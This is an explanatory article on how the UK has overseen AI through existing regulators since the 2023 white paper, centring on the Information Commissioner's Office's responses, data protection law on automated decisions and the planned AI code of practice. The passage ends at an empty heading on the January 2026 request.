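# The UK Information Commissioner's Office and regulator-led AI oversight since the 2023 white paper

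## How the 2023 white paper divided AI oversight among existing regulators

The United Kingdom has no AI regulator and no general AI law. Since March 2023 its governments have relied on existing regulators, each overseeing AI in its own field, such as medicines, banking, energy or broadcasting. One of them, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforced the law on personal data (information about identifiable living people) until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over its functions. Because much AI uses personal data, the arrangement gave the ICO more work than it gave most regulators.

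In Britain, a regulator is a public body whose powers and duties usually come from an Act of Parliament. Ministers tend to have a say in who runs it and what it can spend, but they do not decide its cases. A white paper is a statement of government policy that often comes before a bill and has no legal force of its own. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* is a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry responsible for AI. DSIT's secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023.

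### Why the government chose existing regulators

DSIT wanted to fix the way rules affecting AI were scattered across different areas of law. It gave the example of a fictional insurer that sets premiums by algorithm and has to consider data protection, equality, consumer and financial services rules, with little help in understanding how they fit together. Businesses told the department that regulators made conflicting demands and that some risks fell into gaps between regulators. DSIT also worried that a confident regulator might stretch its remit to fill such a gap and make the confusion worse.

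DSIT decided against a single AI regulator, mainly because it wanted to regulate uses of AI and not the technology. A chatbot that handles returns for an online clothes shop carries different risks from a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis, and the health and consumer regulators already employ people who understand the difference. Those regulators can also weigh the harm of not using AI, which in a hospital may be considerable. DSIT also argued that a new cross-sector body would "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the existing regulators.

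This last argument seems the weakest, since the department's initial complaint was about conflict among the existing regulators. The argument against haste is better. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in a review that rushed rules could stifle innovation, and ministers thought they lacked the evidence to write good ones. By regulating uses of AI, ministers also avoided having to define it in law. DSIT described AI loosely by two traits: adaptivity, which makes a system's results hard to explain, and autonomy, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for them.

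### The five principles

To hold the regulators to a common line, the government gave them five principles, which build on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people behind them should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, in a degree that matches the risk.
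- Fairness: AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: someone should oversee each system effectively, and it should be clear who answers for it.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

Few people would object to any of these principles. That is partly their purpose, but it is also part of the difficulty, because nearly everything depends on how a regulator interprets "fair" or "appropriate". The ICO, which already enforced statutory principles with some of the same names, sent the government its comments in April 2023.

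### How the arrangement works, step by step

The government issues the principles, and each regulator decides which of them matter in its field and applies them with the powers its own legislation provides. DSIT expected regulators to publish guidance on how the principles fit with existing law and on what compliance looks like, and to write it jointly where their remits overlap. In another of DSIT's invented examples, a recruitment firm uses software to shortlist job applicants. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance, which might cover what to tell applicants, how to test the software for bias and how a rejected applicant can complain.

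If the firm ignores the guidance and its software marks women down, it may have broken the Equality Act. If it has also misused the applicants' details, it may have broken data protection law. But no regulator can penalise it for breaching the fairness principle alone, because the principles are non-statutory, meaning they exist in government policy and not in an Act. DSIT also said explicitly that its initial approach created no new rights or routes to redress, so the rejected applicant can rely only on existing law.

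Regulators also have to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, checking whether an algorithm treats ethnic groups fairly may require data on ethnicity, which people have good reason to keep private. DSIT left such cases to regulators' judgement and asked them to share their reasoning where possible.

The government kept a third set of tasks for itself, which it called the central functions. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, look ahead for new ones, write guidance for regulators and identify where regulators interpreted the same principle differently. They would also support a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators advise an organisation while it develops a new product. They would educate businesses and the public, and check that UK practice fitted with rules abroad. Above all, they would evaluate whether the framework was working and advise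 ministers on changes.

If no regulator covered a serious risk, officials would propose a remedy, such as widening an existing body's remit or passing a new law. Self-driving cars were an example, because road safety law relied on licensing human drivers, and no regulator could change that alone. However, the central functions included no power to give regulators orders, and DSIT promised that they would not undermine regulators' independence. The department left open whether an independent body should eventually run the central functions.

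An AI product may pass from the developer of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) through several other firms before it reaches the company that uses it. DSIT thought it too soon to say which of them should be responsible for complying with the principles, so regulators have to rely on their own legislation. Data protection law, for instance, puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor" that handles the data on the controller's behalf.

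### The duty that never arrived

The principles were initially non-statutory, but DSIT expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to them after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows". English law already requires public bodies to have due regard to equality, for example, and courts check whether they considered it properly, not whether they reached a particular result. Under the AI duty, a regulator would similarly have had to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still have concluded that one of them called for no action in its field.

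The duty would have bound regulators, not companies. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles, and a regulator that acts outside its legislation risks losing in court. The duty would have supplied that basis and given reluctant regulators a reason to start. DSIT reserved the right to drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

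The department asked about the duty in a public consultation that drew 409 responses, according to the official consultation page, DSIT's *AI regulation* (2023). The government replied in February 2024 and left the principles non-statutory. Ministers also wrote to regulators that month to ask for their plans. The Conservatives lost office in July 2024, and no government since has put the duty into law.

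Labour's 2024 manifesto instead proposed binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. These rules would not have strengthened the five principles. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), found in October 2026 that the government had introduced no such legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them.

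Labour kept the Conservative arrangement. Baroness Lloyd, a DSIT minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK". Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, which quotes Lloyd, describes a change of emphasis from the Conservatives, who wanted regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, to Labour, whose AI Opportunities Action Plan urged regulators to promote innovation. This contrast is probably overstated, because the white paper already had "pro-innovation" in its title and DSIT used it to ask regulators to favour growth.

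Pressure for legislation grew during 2026, when two parliamentary committees called for it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also recommended a new AI regulator, while the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) dealt with the most advanced models. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), would not commit either way, telling the business committee's chair in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks to address.

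The nearest thing to an AI law was a clause that the government proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The bill had not passed by 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out the government's position. He called for international agreement on AI safety through the G20, which the UK chairs in 2027, and announced a cabinet committee on AI. The published account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), includes no AI bill.

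Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that dedicated UK legislation would have to wait for the international effort. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on the BBC, warning that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). The five principles therefore had the same legal status in early December 2026 as when DSIT published them.

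### What the ICO could do

The ICO's powers over AI came from the UK GDPR, the main UK law on the use of personal data, and the Data Protection Act 2018, not from the white paper. Under the Act the ICO could demand information from an organisation, carry out a compulsory audit, and order it to change or stop what it was doing with personal data. For the most serious breaches it could fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The law also requires safeguards for solely automated decisions, those made about a person without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The usual example is a computer's refusal of a loan.

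Organisations can appeal ICO fines to a tribunal, and the appeals can be slow. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition database from internet photographs. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO lacked jurisdiction. The ICO won its own appeal in October 2025, but two months later Clearview obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to Bird & Bird. Much of the ICO's AI work was less coercive. It wrote guidance, ran a sandbox and audited willing companies, including suppliers of AI recruitment tools, who accepted all of its roughly 300 recommendations.

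Ministers could not tell the ICO whom to investigate or how to interpret the law. Without a duty on the ICO to have due regard to the white paper's five principles, the government could therefore only ask it to apply them.

Unlike most of the other regulators in the scheme, the ICO also had no specific sector to oversee. The energy regulator deals with energy companies and the Financial Conduct Authority with financial firms. Data protection law applies to nearly any organisation that handles personal data, so the ICO's remit covered a hospital, a supermarket and an AI developer that trains a model on people's web posts. Its data protection powers do not extend to AI that handles no personal data, which could include one of DSIT's examples of low-risk AI, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery.

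### The forum for regulators whose work overlaps

The ICO's remit is so wide that its work often overlaps with that of other regulators. When the white paper was published, the ICO already belonged to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which dates from 2020 and also includes the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. The forum has no legal powers. Its members share information, do joint research and try to resolve conflicts between their regimes.

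Twelve days before the white paper came out, Donelan (2023), in a letter titled *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, proposed three jobs for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): helping regulators work together on the principles, supplying its research on future technology to the government's central risk assessment, and helping to set up an AI sandbox. Donelan also asked whether the forum could support regulators outside its membership. But DSIT conceded in the white paper that the DRCF was not created to deliver all the central functions, so the government took them on itself.

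### From the ICO to the Information Commission

The ICO was legally a "corporation sole", an office in which one person, the Information Commissioner, held all the powers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a body whose executive and non-executive members make decisions together. The change took effect on 30 September 2026 and did not alter the regulator's role, responsibilities or powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Paul Arnold leads the Commission as interim chief executive, alongside seven non-executive members. The government was still recruiting a chair on the day of the handover.

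The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took over from DSIT as the Commission's sponsor in July 2026, according to DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026). The sponsor deals with the regulator on the government's behalf, but the Commission remains directly accountable to Parliament.

The transfer was part of the break-up of DSIT. Donelan had told the DRCF in 2023 that the UK at last had a single department for science and technology. Three years later Burnham divided up its work, and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. This left AI policy and data protection policy in different departments. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), published that July, warned that such a split could make good decisions harder in an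 already complicated field. It is also unclear who now looks after the central functions. The Cabinet Office's summary of the changes, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigns AI strategy to the Cabinet Office but does not mention the central functions.

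## What the ICO told the government about the five principles

The ICO commented on the government's AI principles in September 2022, when they were still a proposal, and again on 11 April 2023, thirteen days after the white paper came out. It supported the plan both times. Its reservations were mostly about how the new principles would fit with the law it already enforced.

### The warning of September 2022

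In July 2022 DCMS, which ran AI policy before DSIT existed, proposed an early version of the framework in a policy paper. In *The Information Commissioner's response to DCMS's AI Regulation Policy Paper*, the ICO agreed that regulators should focus on how people develop and use AI rather than on the technology itself. A law written for one technology may become obsolete as fast as the technology changes, whereas regulators can apply a technology-neutral law to later technologies. The ICO also wanted regulators to judge AI in context, as data protection law already does. For instance, the kind of explanation that would help someone depends on the setting.

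The ICO's main warning was about the principles being non-statutory. It pointed out that several of them were already legal obligations for anyone developing or using AI with personal data. Article 5 of the UK GDPR requires fairness and transparency, and Article 22 gave people ways to challenge solely automated decisions. A company that read in a government document that fairness was a non-statutory principle might well conclude that it was optional. The ICO therefore asked for a detailed analysis of the laws that already put the principles into effect, and of any important gaps or overlaps between regulators.

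The ICO also argued that the AI uses that matter most for public policy process personal data and so fall within its remit. The ICO has an interest in saying this, but the claim is largely true of hiring, lending and policing. It is less true of a model that helps criminals write malicious software, because the harm has little to do with how anyone handled personal data.

### How closely the principles match the law

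By April 2023 the ICO had seen the final principles. Darling and De Souza of the law firm DLA Piper quote it as telling DSIT that they "map closely to those found within the UK data protection framework". The names match, but a comparison with the nearest rules in the UK GDPR shows that the contents match less well.

| White paper principle | Nearest data protection rule | Where the match is loose |
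|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Security and accuracy of personal data (Article 5) | A warehouse robot that injures someone may break no data protection rule. |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Transparency (Article 5); information about the logic of solely automated decisions (Articles 13 and 14) | The law serves the people whose data an organisation uses. DSIT also had in mind regulators and engineers who need explanations. |
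| Fairness | Fairness (Article 5) | DSIT's version also covers unfair market outcomes and the legal rights of companies. |
| Accountability and governance | Accountability (Article 5) | The law makes controllers answer for personal data. DSIT wanted clear responsibility along the whole supply chain. |
| Contestability and redress | Safeguards for solely automated decisions (Article 22, replaced in February 2026 by Articles 22A to 22D) | DSIT's version covers any harmful AI decision, including one that a person approved. |

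Article 5 also contains three principles with no counterpart in the white paper, so a company could follow all five of the government's principles and still break data protection law. Under these three, an organisation has to collect personal data for a specified purpose, hold no more of it than that purpose needs, and keep it no longer than necessary. They are arguably the hardest rules for an AI developer to follow, because developers usually want a great deal of data and may not know in advance what the model will do.

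The ICO asked regulators to interpret the principles compatibly with data protection law, so that businesses would not face two meanings of the same word. This is sensible wherever a system uses personal data. It would be harder to justify as a general rule, because financial and competition regulators have their own ideas of fairness, and data protection law offers little help with an unfair market.

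### Three objections to the wording

Lawyers at three firms published accounts of the ICO's April 2023 response, and these agree on its substance. The fullest, Ropes & Gray's *UK Information Commissioner responds to Government's AI White Paper* (2023), sets out three places where the ICO wanted DSIT to change or clarify the text.

The ICO wanted the white paper's definition of fairness to mention the development of AI systems as well as their use. The government had asked everyone involved in an AI system to consider definitions of fairness "appropriate to a system's use, outcomes and the application of relevant law". Under data protection law, fairness applies as soon as a developer starts to collect personal data, so a company can act unfairly by training a model on people's data in ways they would never expect, even if it never releases the model. This was mainly a drafting point, since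 the government said a few paragraphs later that design and training had to comply with the UK GDPR, but a developer who read only the definition could easily have missed that.

The ICO also objected to the principle of contestability and redress. DSIT expected regulators to clarify how people could challenge AI decisions and to "implement proportionate measures" to make outcomes contestable. The ICO replied that this is normally the job of the organisation that uses the AI. A bank that uses AI to refuse a loan, for example, has the applicant's file and can change the decision, while the ICO doesn't have the file or enough staff to hear every refused borrower's appeal. The ICO suggested a more modest role for regulators, "making people more aware of their rights in the context of AI", according to Willoughby's *ICO Response to UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation*. DSIT also said that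 regulators should encourage organisations to give people ways to challenge decisions, so the two sides probably disagreed less than their wording suggested.

The last objection had the most legal substance. In an annex, DSIT told regulators that when an AI decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, regulators would need to consider whether to require the operator to justify it to the people affected. The ICO answered that where Article 22 applied, the operator already had to be able to give a justification, and that if another regulator decided not to require one, companies might wrongly believe they did not have to provide it.

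The ICO was right that the law was stricter than the white paper, but it may have overstated what the law required. Article 22 provided for human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, but its text did not mention justification. Separately, as the ICO explains in *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, an organisation had to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". An employer could describe in general how its software scores applicants without telling a rejected applicant why she failed. The ICO's reading is a good one, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, but an employer could have disputed that reading.

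### Guidance, a sandbox and money

The rest of the response covered who would do the work and who would pay for it. The ICO welcomed a central function that would bring regulators together, but pointed out that regulators, independently of the government, produce guidance on the laws they supervise. It asked DSIT to explain which guidance would come from officials and which from regulators, and to work through the DRCF. Otherwise a company might have two documents on fairness, one from a ministry and one from the regulator that could fine it.

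DSIT also wanted regulators to write guidance jointly. The ICO advised the government to find out first what guidance AI developers would use, and expected them to get more from guidance on a particular sector or use than from joint guidance on each principle. This seems right, because a firm that screens job applicants wants to know the rules for doing that. DSIT's own example of joint guidance, which was on recruitment, was closer to this than to general guidance on each principle.

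On the proposed sandbox, the ICO could draw on experience of running its own. It made three recommendations:

- The sandbox should take in all digital innovation, because few innovators work only on AI.
- It should offer quick advice on the law, timed to fit the development of a product. Longer and more intensive trials would reach fewer businesses and would mainly suit fields such as finance and medicine, where a product may need authorisation before launch.
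- It should give priority to projects that are unusually innovative, face high regulatory barriers or promise wide economic, social or environmental benefits.

The ICO and its DRCF partners were already designing a pilot of a joint advice service along these lines.

The ICO also warned about cost. Because it covers the whole economy, it would have to tailor guidance to many sectors and agree it with each sector's regulator, so it asked for talks on funding.

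### A rejected job applicant, then and now

Suppose a retailer asks all job applicants to take an online aptitude test. Software rejects everyone who scores below a threshold, and nobody at the company looks at the results. One rejected applicant thinks the test was unfair.

Under the white paper's principles, she should be able to learn that the retailer used AI and to contest the result if it harmed her. The retailer should have made sure the test did not discriminate. Regulators should have considered whether to make the retailer justify its decision.

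Her enforceable right in 2023 came from Article 22, and it was strong. The article began with a general right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects (Fieldfisher, *Article 22*). The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022) used almost exactly this case as an example of a significant decision, describing an employer who chooses interviewees entirely by their results in an online aptitude test.

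The retailer could therefore use the software in this way only if one of three exceptions applied:

- The decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant.
- Domestic law required or authorised it, with suitable safeguards.
- The applicant had given explicit consent.

The retailer might have argued that automation was necessary because it could not read thousands of applications by hand, but the test for necessity is strict. Consent is also difficult to rely on, because someone who wants a job cannot easily refuse. If the retailer relied on the contract or on consent, it had to let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. It also had to tell her about the automated decision-making, the logic involved and the likely consequences.

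The retailer could have avoided Article 22 by having a person review the result before it took effect, but only if that person was free to change it. The ICO said a "token gesture" of human involvement would not be enough.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. The retailer no longer needs one of the three exceptions to reject her automatically, but it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using her data. It must have safeguards that give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These duties fall on the retailer even if it bought the software from a supplier, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

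Stricter limits remain for special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. If the software took the applicant's disability into account, the retailer would need her explicit consent. Without it, the retailer would have to show a substantial public interest, and also that the decision was either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

The government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles to innovation, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Parliament during the bill's passage that, except where special category data was involved, the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. Both descriptions are fair. The ICO had sided with the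 government in 2022, supporting an earlier plan to turn Article 22 from a general prohibition into a right to specific safeguards.

In practice, the change moves much of the burden from the employer to the applicant. The retailer used to need a special justification before using the software, but now the applicant has to notice what happened and object. This works only if employers tell applicants what they are doing. The ICO's *Recruitment Rewired*, published in 2026, found that many employers with automated hiring tools were probably making solely automated decisions without telling candidates properly, and that several did not know or did not acknowledge that they were doing so.

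The white paper's contestability principle goes further than the law in one respect, because DSIT did not limit it to decisions made without human involvement. If a recruiter properly considers the test score and then rejects the applicant, the principle would still apply, but the rules on solely automated decisions would not, under either version. The 2025 Act also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they can change the law that the regulator enforces.

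### The planned code of practice

The ICO is also due to produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In January 2025 it promised the government a single set of rules for businesses that develop or use AI. A year later, in a letter to the prime minister and two colleagues, the ICO said it had worked with the government on the secondary legislation needed to turn those rules into a statutory code.

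Section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the 2025 Act inserted, allows ministers to require a code on a subject they choose. They used this power in regulations made on 16 April 2026, which came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The regulations place a duty on the regulator alone. The code must cover the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, and must include guidance on children's data.

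Ministers deliberately left AI undefined, which means they can order a code without dictating its contents. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) records that Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told a Commons committee that there was no agreed definition and that the ICO should have discretion over what to include.

The procedure is slower than for ordinary guidance, which the regulator can issue on its own authority. The regulator must consult the minister, publish a draft and an impact assessment, and set up a panel of experts and of people the code is likely to affect. It must publish its reasons for rejecting any change the panel recommends. The panel may not consider national security. The regulator sends the final version to the minister, who lays it before Parliament, and either House then has 40 days to block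 it.

Murray called such codes "authoritative, non-binding guidance", while Arnold & Porter's lawyers think the code will carry much more weight than non-binding guidance. Section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018 supports both views. Nobody is liable to legal proceedings merely for failing to follow a code. But either side can use the code as evidence in court, and a court or tribunal must take into account any relevant provision that was in force at the time. The regulator must do the same when carrying out its data protection functions.

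Suppose a manager at the retailer had approved the rejections in batches, and the code advised against this. The regulator could not fine the retailer for ignoring that advice, but both the regulator and a tribunal on appeal would have to consider it when deciding whether the manager's involvement was meaningful. They have no such duty to consider the five principles, so the code will give the regulator's interpretation of fairness or transparency a legal weight that the government did not give its own interpretation.

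Work on the code was still under way in autumn 2026. From 31 March to 29 May, the ICO had consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter's lawyers treat as the best available sign of what it will expect. On 8 October the regulator, still using the ICO's name, published a 37-page call for evidence on AI agents, systems that can book, buy or search on a person's behalf. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator asked, among other things, how companies decide who is the controller when an agent acts. The answers are due by 20 November and will inform the code, which the lawyers did not expect to take effect before 2027.

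## How ministers asked for the ICO's plans and what it published

Parliament had given ministers the power to order the code of practice, but no such power over most of the ICO's other work on AI, so they wrote letters. In February 2024, December 2024 and January 2026 they asked groups of regulators that included the ICO for their plans or ideas, and the ICO answered each time. The requests had no legal force, but ministers have a say in a regulator's budget and appointments. They also published both of their letters about AI, so any regulator that ignored one would have done so publicly.

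### The request of February 2024

Donelan and ministers from other departments wrote to thirteen regulators. Donelan (2024), in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, told Ofcom that industry, academics and civil society had broadly welcomed the white paper but wanted more detail on how regulators would apply it. Businesses needed that detail to prepare, and civil society needed it to look for gaps. She therefore asked Ofcom for an update on its strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024.

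The tone was polite. Donelan accepted that an independent regulator was "best placed to determine its form and substance". She also mentioned that a statutory duty to consider the five principles might become necessary later, which a regulator could have taken as a mild warning. An annex, addressed to regulators in general, suggested contents for the update:

- how AI fell within the regulator's responsibilities, and under which legislation
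- what it had done to adopt the principles, with concrete examples where possible
- the guidance it had issued or planned
- its work on AI risks, from discrimination to cyber security and deliberate misuse
- where its remit overlapped with those of other regulators, and what they were doing together
- its capability to deal with AI, compared with the capability it needed
- its plans for the next twelve months, including how it would fill any gaps

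On capability, Donelan asked how many people worked partly or fully on AI, how much money the regulator had set aside for it, and which skills the regulator needed, with numbers if possible. These figures would have been the most useful part of the exercise, because the white paper gave regulators extra work and outsiders could not easily tell whether they had the staff for it. But everything in the annex was optional, so regulators could leave the figures out.

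DSIT's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* (2024) calls the recipients an "initial set" and encourages other regulators to publish updates too. All thirteen recipients replied, and the UK government's web page *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024), dated 1 May, links to their answers. The government promised to review the updates as part of its wider work on the framework, but it had little time to do so because the Conservatives lost office two months later.

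### The ICO's strategy of April 2024

The ICO called its reply *Regulating AI: the ICO's strategic approach*. *The UK ICO Publishes Its Strategy on AI Governance*, by the Skadden lawyers Simon, Levi and colleagues, gives the publication date as 30 April, while another law firm, Slaughter and May, gives it as 1 May.

The ICO began with the risks of AI, which can come from the setting in which an organisation uses it, such as a hospital or a police force, from the way developers build it, or from the personal data involved. The ICO acknowledged that many AI risks, including those to national security and elections, fall outside data protection law. It was working with the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, on the risks within the ICO's remit.

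The ICO nevertheless saw no need for "new, extensive, cross-cutting legislation", as Given (2024) reports in *ICO Sets Out Strategic Approach To AI*. It wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly and empower them to hold organisations to account. A regulator would probably prefer a bigger budget to a new rival, but the argument is reasonable for harms that some regulator already covers. It is weaker for harms that no regulator covers, because more money does not widen a regulator's legal powers.

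The ICO repeated its view that data protection law already served most of the same aims as the five principles, and said it therefore had "active experience" of putting the principles into practice. By then, DSIT's guidance to regulators had removed one of the ICO's earlier worries by making clear, as Slaughter and May notes, that the government was not trying to replace or contradict the definitions in regulators' own legislation.

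Simon and colleagues go too far in reading the strategy as a sign that the ICO was not seeking complete compliance with data protection law. They rely on a passage in which the ICO says that organisations must mitigate and manage risks but need not always remove them completely. Although some duties vary with risk, such as the duty to keep data secure, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data however small the risk, and the ICO did not offer to waive that requirement. An organisation that finds a high risk it cannot sufficiently reduce must also consult the ICO.

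The criticism of what the ICO left out of its strategy is stronger. Developers wanted to know which legal grounds would allow them to train a model on personal data, and how the requirement to specify a purpose applied to them. The ICO gave no specific answers in the strategy and referred readers to its consultations.

#### Priorities and services

The ICO's priorities included foundation models, biometrics such as facial recognition, children, and high-risk uses in education, healthcare, recruitment and financial services. Much of the rest was a list of existing work, which Donelan had said would be acceptable. The ICO had published its first report on AI and big data in 2014, and had since issued guidance on AI in general, automated decisions, explaining AI decisions, biometric recognition and checking people's ages online. It also offered a toolkit for assessing risks and mentioned three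 enforcement cases.

According to Simon and colleagues, the ICO chose whom to approach for its voluntary audits using complaints, reported data breaches, press coverage and other information. In spring 2024 it was auditing suppliers of AI age checks and recruitment tools. A company with a new product could also apply to the sandbox or ask the ICO's innovation advice service a question.

The ICO planned workshops with its DRCF partners on how the AI principles, especially transparency and accountability, fitted the different regulatory regimes. It also promised a joint statement on foundation models with the Competition and Markets Authority later in 2024, according to Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI*. The joint advice service it had been designing with its partners in 2023 became the DRCF AI and Digital Hub, a government-funded pilot. The hub was meant for innovators whose questions concerned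 more than one regulator, such as a firm whose AI gives financial advice using customers' personal data.

The ICO was itself using AI for a customer service chatbot and to sort emails, and was developing a tool to find websites with unlawful cookie banners. It expected nearly all of its data protection jobs to involve AI to some extent in future.

It is doubtful whether the ICO gave the figures Donelan had asked for. Four law firms summarised the strategy, and none mentions a number of staff or a budget for AI. This is only weak evidence, because the firms' clients care more about what the regulator expects of them than about its staffing. But at least one summary would probably have mentioned a striking figure, particularly as the ICO was arguing that regulators needed more resources.

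### Which promises the ICO kept

By January 2025, the ICO had finished its series of consultations on generative AI and published both its response and the promised report on AI in recruitment.

The guidance update went less well. The ICO had said it would consult in spring 2025 on revising its general guidance on AI and its guidance on automated decisions. The revisions were to reflect the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which fell when the 2024 election was called. Its replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act, did not become law until June 2025, and the ICO would have struggled to write guidance on provisions that Parliament was still debating.

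The later delay is harder to excuse. The ICO promised to consult on automated decisions by the end of 2025, then moved the date to "Winter 2025/2026", as Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* records. The consultation opened on 31 March 2026, about a year later than first planned. By then the new rules on automated decisions had been in force for nearly two months, and employers had not had even draft guidance on what they meant.

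The ICO said the final text would follow in summer 2026, according to Arnold & Porter. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

### The growth commitments of January 2025

On 24 December 2024, the Labour prime minister, chancellor and business secretary asked the main regulators for reforms that could boost economic growth. The request was not specifically about AI. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, replied on 16 January 2025, according to Scali's *Information Commissioner’s open letter to the UK Prime Minister*.

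Edwards offered commitments, and Slaughter and May pointed out that the ICO had already been planning some of them. One commitment was a single set of rules on AI, which became the planned code of practice. The other four on the ICO's later list were cheaper compliance for small businesses, a new kind of sandbox, easier rules for privacy-friendly advertising and clearer guidance on sending data abroad.

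The sandbox was the most ambitious of these. In its existing sandbox, the ICO could advise a company but not exempt it from the law. Edwards proposed to let businesses set aside specific requirements for a limited time while they tested an idea. The ICO needed new legislation for this because data protection law did not permit such tests in the real world. Slaughter and May asked whether an exemption should also stop people from suing the company for what would otherwise be a breach. Without such a bar, the ICO's permission might not protect the company, but the bar would take away a remedy from people whose data the company used in the test.

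A year later the ICO reported progress to ministers. It had published the guidance on sending data abroad. The training platform for small businesses and the ICO's evidence to the government on advertising were both due in the spring. The government's Regulatory Innovation Office had paid for a study of the new sandbox, for which the ICO was convening a citizens' jury. In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that it would legislate for sandboxes across the economy, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026). By November the ICO had concluded that a statutory sandbox was feasible, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

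The ICO also told ministers that it had generated about £233 million of economic value for businesses over five years. This is the ICO's own estimate, and the regulator has an interest in a high figure because ministers are pressing it to promote growth.

### The June 2025 strategy

In June 2025 the ICO published a more detailed AI plan, *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, in which it set itself four tasks: write the code of practice, get developers of foundation models to train them lawfully, make automated decisions fair in recruitment and public services, and keep police use of facial recognition proportionate. The list was narrower than the one in the 2024 strategy. Financial services, for instance, were no longer a priority.

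The ICO justified the plan partly by arguing that public distrust holds back the use of AI. It cited surveys in which 54% of adults had some concerns about the effect of police facial recognition on civil liberties. Concern about using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. Only 8% of UK organisations said in 2024 that they used AI decision-making tools when handling personal data.

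These figures are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. A small company may have no AI decision-making tool because it makes few decisions that need one, which has little to do with public opinion of welfare algorithms. The argument was still useful to the ICO, because if trust leads to adoption and adoption leads to growth, then protecting people's data helps produce the growth ministers want.

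By March 2026 the ICO was questioning eleven developers of foundation models about how they complied with the law, according to its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). It was also talking to the Department for Work and Pensions about automated decisions and auditing police forces. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handled personal data or promised to. According to Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026), the ICO accepted that some problems remained, such as how someone can have their details removed from a model already trained on them.

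### The request of January 2026

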